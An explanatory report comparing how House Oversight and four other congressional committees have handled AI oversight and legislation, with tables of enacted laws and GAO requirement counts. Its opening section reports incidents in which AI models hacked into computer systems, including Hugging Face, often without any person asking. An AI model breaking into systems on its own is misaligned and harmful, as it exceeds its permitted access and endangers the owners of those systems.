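In October 2026, Robert Garcia, by then the senior Democrat on House Oversight, and Raskin, who had moved to the same position on Judiciary, wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, for advice on official business. They argued that the president's exchanges with chatbots belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act, and asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Whether a chatbot conversation is a government record is a good question for House Oversight. But neither man chaired a committee, so the minority could again request a briefing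 but not compel one.

Two subcommittees jointly held the most recent hearing on December 2, 2026 (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). It followed six months of incidents in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others hacked into computer systems. In one, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software.

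Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies starting in January. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fell short. At least one gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which makes intent a condition of criminal liability. Johnson pointed out that in many cases where an AI broke into a system, no person had asked it to.

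The witnesses disagreed less than the members did. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to require testing before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors lighter regulation, preferred to use existing law, especially the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive and unfair business practices. But he blamed the incidents on human decisions about how to set up the tests, and thought the law could hold companies responsible when those decisions were careless. He told the subcommittees that regulators could define a duty to reduce grave risks from the most advanced AI if current law proved too weak, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

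It is too soon to expect results from a hearing held three days ago. The closest thing to a matching bill is the outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks. It came out in November, so the hearing did not prompt it. A subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, which is separate from Senate Homeland Security, will hold its own session on December 10. The House committee's *Not If, But When* describes the session as covering advanced AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident. Other committees are responsible for most of what the witnesses wanted, so the Democrats' promises are more realistic on investigations than on new rules.

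### Were the hearings worth holding?

NetChoice assessed one bill and the Chamber of Commerce one proposal, and neither judged the committee's AI work as a whole. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security policy, came closer to a general demand in his December 2026 testimony. He called for "Congressional leadership" on cybersecurity in the institute's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), but he was addressing Congress and did not evaluate the committee.

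A critic of the committee would have plenty of evidence. Two successive chairs promised bipartisan facial recognition legislation, and neither delivered it. A bill that the committee passed 36 to 3 then sat for nine months. Burlison complained in December 2026 that Congress takes two or three years to produce a regulation, by which time the technology has changed. He was arguing for caution, but the committee has had the same difficulty.

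Hearings arguably teach members about a subject and make officials answer for their agencies in public. There is some evidence that these hearings taught members. Ocasio-Cortez called for action on facial recognition in 2019, Comer received GAO's survey in 2021, and in 2024 both backed a bill that would have required agencies to disclose such systems. Their interest may have had other causes, but the committee kept asking what systems the government was using and who knew about them.

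The FBI is the best example of the second. In June 2019, one of its officials sat beside Goodwin while she told the committee that five recommendations remained open. In a June 2021 report that Goodwin signed, GAO said the Justice Department had addressed all six recommendations from 2016. Most had still been open after three years of audit follow-up, but they were closed within two years of the hearing. This suggests that public embarrassment helped, though GAO kept pressing throughout and one case cannot separate the two effects.

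The committee could still do more on the same case. The Justice Department put its final facial recognition policy on hold, so the Drug Enforcement Administration paused work on its own interim policy, and ATF has not drafted one. As of March 2026, nearly five years after the audit, neither agency had assessed the risks of the outside systems its investigators use. At a hearing, the committee could ask the department's officials to explain the delay on the record.

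## How does its record compare with those of the other four committees?

Of the five committees, House Science has produced the most enacted AI law, nearly all of it about research and technical standards. Senate Homeland Security wrote most of the law on how agencies use AI, with House Oversight as its partner on two out of three laws. The two commerce committees have the broadest authority over private companies, but they have produced only one AI law that binds those companies.

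### The laws they produced

The table covers the main AI laws from the five committees between 2018 and 2025. It leaves out military AI, which the Armed Services committees handle in the yearly defense authorization.

| Law | Year | Committee that wrote it | Committee that moved it in the other chamber | Must-pass law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | 2020 | Senate Homeland Security, with later changes in the House text | House Oversight | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 |
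| National AI Initiative Act | 2020 (in force January 2021) | House Science | Unclear; the subject belonged to Senate Commerce | Defense authorization for 2021 |
| AI provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act | 2022 | House Science and Senate Commerce | Each worked on its own chamber's text | None |
| AI Training Act | 2022 | Senate Homeland Security | House Oversight | None |
| Advancing American AI Act | 2022 | Senate Homeland Security | No separate House committee vote on the bill | Defense authorization for 2023 |
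| Take It Down Act | 2025 | Senate Commerce | House Energy and Commerce | None |

### Senate Homeland Security and the laws of 2022

The AI Training Act requires OMB to train officials outside the Defense Department who buy and manage AI. The course must cover how AI works, what it can do for the government, and risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. OMB must offer it at least once a year and update it every two years until the law expires in 2032.

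Gary Peters, who chaired Senate Homeland Security, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, sponsored the AI Training Act, which the Senate passed in December 2021. Maloney and Comer introduced a House companion in May 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate bill to train acquisition workforce on AI gets House counterpart* (2022). House Oversight amended the companion and approved it by voice vote five days later, ProPublica's record of the bill shows. But the House then passed the Senate's bill instead, unchanged, by 393 votes to 29, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Training Act*, so House Oversight's amendments cannot have become law.

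The committee's help still mattered. Maloney and Comer managed the Senate bill on the floor, and their speeches in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) show both committee leaders urging its passage, the kind of agreement a bill needs to pass under suspension of the rules. Comer credited the idea to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence rather than to either committee. Congress had set up that advisory body in 2018, and it wanted better AI training for federal workers. House members have since tried to extend the training to more of the executive branch, most recently with the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025).

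House Oversight's part in the Advancing American AI Act is much harder to find. That law made AI use case inventories a legal requirement, required OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and government data, and mandated four pilot projects. Peters's bill went to Senate Homeland Security in April 2021, and the committee took it up three weeks later, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. In October 2022, Peters and Portman offered it as an amendment to the defense authorization bill (Defense One, 2022). The separate bill never passed the Senate, so it never reached House Oversight for a vote. Negotiators probably consulted House Oversight's staff, since the subject was in the committee's jurisdiction, but there is no House Oversight text to compare with the statute.

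Senate Homeland Security had less success after 2022. Its most ambitious attempt was Peters's PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies classify their AI uses by risk, test high-risk ones before use, and put specific protections into contracts. It would also have banned some uses, including software that assigns emotions to people based on their faces and systems that give people social scores. House Oversight's H.R. 7532 relied mainly on disclosure and contained no such bans.

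The Senate bill also drew a more partisan vote than H.R. 7532, which House Oversight approved 36 to 3. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records a party-line vote of 8 to 3 in July 2024, with Republicans casting all three votes against. Four absent Republicans added their opposition for the record. Thom Tillis, the bill's Republican cosponsor, did not sit on the committee. Peters filed the report on December 16, 2024, two days before House Oversight filed its own on H.R. 7532. Despite the difference in committee support, both bills died when that Congress ended.

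Several smaller Senate bills from the same Congress also failed. One would have required agencies to tell people when AI had a part in decisions about them and to offer a human review, according to FEDweek's *Senate Committee Passes Bills on AI Disclosure; Security of Leased Space*. H.R. 7532 had similar provisions, and the two committees might have had a better chance with a single agreed text than with competing bills.

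### House Science and research law

The National AI Initiative Act began as a bill by Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, then the chair and senior Republican of the House Science Committee. Congress put it into the defense authorization for 2021. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI work, an interagency committee and an expert advisory committee, and it authorized billions of dollars for research, according to CSET (2020), a research center at Georgetown University. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

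On December 8, 2020, the House approved the defense bill, which set up institutions that are still working. The same day, it unanimously adopted a nonbinding resolution on what a national AI strategy should contain. The resolution came from Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, who wrote House Oversight's 2018 white paper. CSET traced the resolution to a project the two members ran with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, so its connection to House Oversight is only indirect.

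Agencies also carried out the research law faster than the AI in Government Act. NIST's framework was due on January 1, 2023, and came out that month, while OMB's first memorandum under the AI in Government Act was thirty months late. The comparison is a little unfair, because a voluntary framework is easier to issue than rules that every agency must follow. NIST also had a longer deadline, and writing standards is its ordinary work.

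House Science shares credit for the AI provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act with Senate Commerce, because the final text drew on separate bills from both chambers. Those provisions expanded NIST's work on AI and set terms for a program that pays for students' AI education in return for government service. House Oversight is one of four committees that must receive reports on the program's results and on the federal AI workforce. It could use those reports to check whether agencies are finding the staff they would need under its own legislation.

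### The commerce committees and private companies

The Take It Down Act is the only law in the table that directly regulates people and companies outside government. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, the chair of Senate Commerce, sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Energy and Commerce approved it 49 to 1 in April 2025, and it became law the next month.

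Energy and Commerce's largest AI proposal failed. In May 2025 its Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to the party's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. Senate rules confine such bills to budget matters, so Senate Commerce rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected along with Democrats. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

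The moratorium would have affected far more people than anything House Oversight has reported. It never became law, but it made preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, central to the later debate. That September, Cruz moved on to a different plan, the SANDBOX Act, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). Energy and Commerce's chair, Brett Guthrie, concentrated on energy and permits for AI. BGR found that almost every committee in Congress was holding hearings and introducing bills on AI.

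### Counting the duties still in force

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the committees' results. It lists 94 AI requirements with government-wide effect that were current as of July 2025, and gives the source of each.

OMB has 15 of these AI duties, nine of them set by statute. One comes from the AI in Government Act, which requires OMB to keep updating its guidance, three come from the AI Training Act, and five come from the Advancing American AI Act. The other six duties come from executive orders and OMB's own memoranda. Senate Homeland Security had a leading part in all nine statutory duties, and House Oversight had a recorded part in four.

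Sorting all 94 in the same way gives this result:

| Source | Requirements | Main committees |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | 19 | House Science |
| Advancing American AI Act | 5 | Senate Homeland Security |
| CHIPS and Science Act | 5 | House Science and Senate Commerce |
| AI in Government Act | 3 | Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight |
| AI Training Act | 3 | Senate Homeland Security, with House Oversight moving it in the House |
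| Executive orders and OMB memoranda | 59 | None |
| Total | 94 | |

Thirty-five requirements come from Congress. House Science had a part in 24, Senate Homeland Security in 11, and House Oversight in six, all of them shared. Senate Commerce had a part in at least five. Energy and Commerce had a part in none, which shows how poorly the tally reflects the work of committees whose main subject is private business; it omits the Take It Down Act, for example.

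The count also gives every entry equal weight. An entry requiring every agency to keep a public inventory of its AI systems counts the same as one for creating the National AI Advisory Committee or one for appointing its members. Some duties are counted more than once, such as the inventories, which have separate entries under the Advancing American AI Act, a 2020 executive order and a 2025 OMB memorandum. One-off tasks with past deadlines, such as the AI job category in the AI in Government Act, are missing because GAO included only requirements with continuing or future work.

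A larger problem is how to credit the executive branch's 59 requirements. Of these, 22 come from M-25-21, the OMB memorandum that cites the AI in Government Act as part of its authority. Adding them would raise House Oversight's shared total from six to 28, which would be too generous because the Act left most of the content to OMB. But six is probably too low, since the Act requires agencies to respond to whatever guidance OMB issues. Another 16 come from a companion memorandum on buying AI, a subject the Advancing American AI Act had directed OMB to address.

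A requirement can be on GAO's list without anyone having met it. By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations that GAO made in December 2023 on federal AI requirements. GAO also cautioned that its list does not cover all oversight of AI, such as the work of congressional committees. House Oversight's request for a survey of facial recognition, for example, would not count in a comparison based on the list.

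### What happened in 2026

House Science remained the most productive House committee at the markup stage. In June 2026 it approved ten AI bills, eight unanimously and the other two with one vote against, according to the committee. One would have NIST run a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI models. Another would create a national resource to give researchers computing power and data. An amendment to a third would have the government's AI testing center study AI systems that do AI research on their own.

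The committee had already approved nine AI bills in September 2024, and four of them, including the research resource, came back under the same names in 2026. Lucas, who chaired the 2024 markup, told members that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements," according to the transcript accompanying *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). That helps explain why they passed so easily, but it evidently did not lead House leaders to move quickly on them.

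The committee found it harder to agree on the testing center's funding than on its tasks. In 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew an amendment that would have raised the center's authorized funding to $100 million, and another that would have let it hire enough technical experts. A bill from the committee directing NIST to help agencies prepare their data for training AI models also came closer to House Oversight's jurisdiction over the management of public information.

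Federal preemption came back in a milder form in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Its opening title would set federal rules for the most advanced AI, and the draft would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also put existing federal AI programs into statute, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Both sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, and Obernolte also chairs a House Science subcommittee. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

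In July a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee's ten bills probably account for most of them. As of December, preemption still appears to be only a proposal, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

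The Senate has gone further on sexual deepfakes. In January 2026 it passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). As with the Take It Down Act, the bill addressed a specific harm that few members wanted to defend, an advantage that broad rules for AI companies have not had.

### Why the records differ

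House Science and the commerce committees have different records mostly because they have different jurisdictions. Few people oppose a bill that gives NIST or the National Science Foundation another task, but a bill that regulates AI companies, or stops states from regulating them, helps some groups and hurts others, and those groups know it. House Oversight falls between the two because its bills impose work on agencies, which rarely fight them in public but can be slow to comply.

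Senate Homeland Security did better than House Oversight even though the two have much the same jurisdiction. Part of the reason is persistence. Portman cosponsored the first AI in Government bill in 2018 and was still working on agency AI with Peters in 2022. Senate procedure probably mattered too, because small House bills often stall in the Senate. A bill on agency management that starts in the Senate, as the AI Training Act did, has passed the harder chamber before it reaches the House.

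Party control explains less than one might expect. Congress passed the two laws of 2020 when Democrats held the House and Republicans the Senate, the three laws of 2022 under Democratic majorities, and the Take It Down Act under Republican ones. The moratorium failed even though Republicans controlled both chambers. A change in committee leadership may have mattered more. Portman retired at the start of 2023, and Rand Paul, who voted against the PREPARED for AI Act, replaced him as the senior Republican on Senate Homeland Security and became its chair in 2025.

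Executive action hurt the records of House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security more than those of the other committees. Both oversee agencies, and the White House could do much of what their bills propose within months through an OMB memorandum. A memorandum cannot authorize money for a network of research institutes or make it a crime to publish a deepfake, as bills from the other committees could.

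The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI for only five years, ending in early 2028. Unless Congress renews the requirement, the public inventories will then depend on executive orders and OMB memoranda, as they did before 2022.
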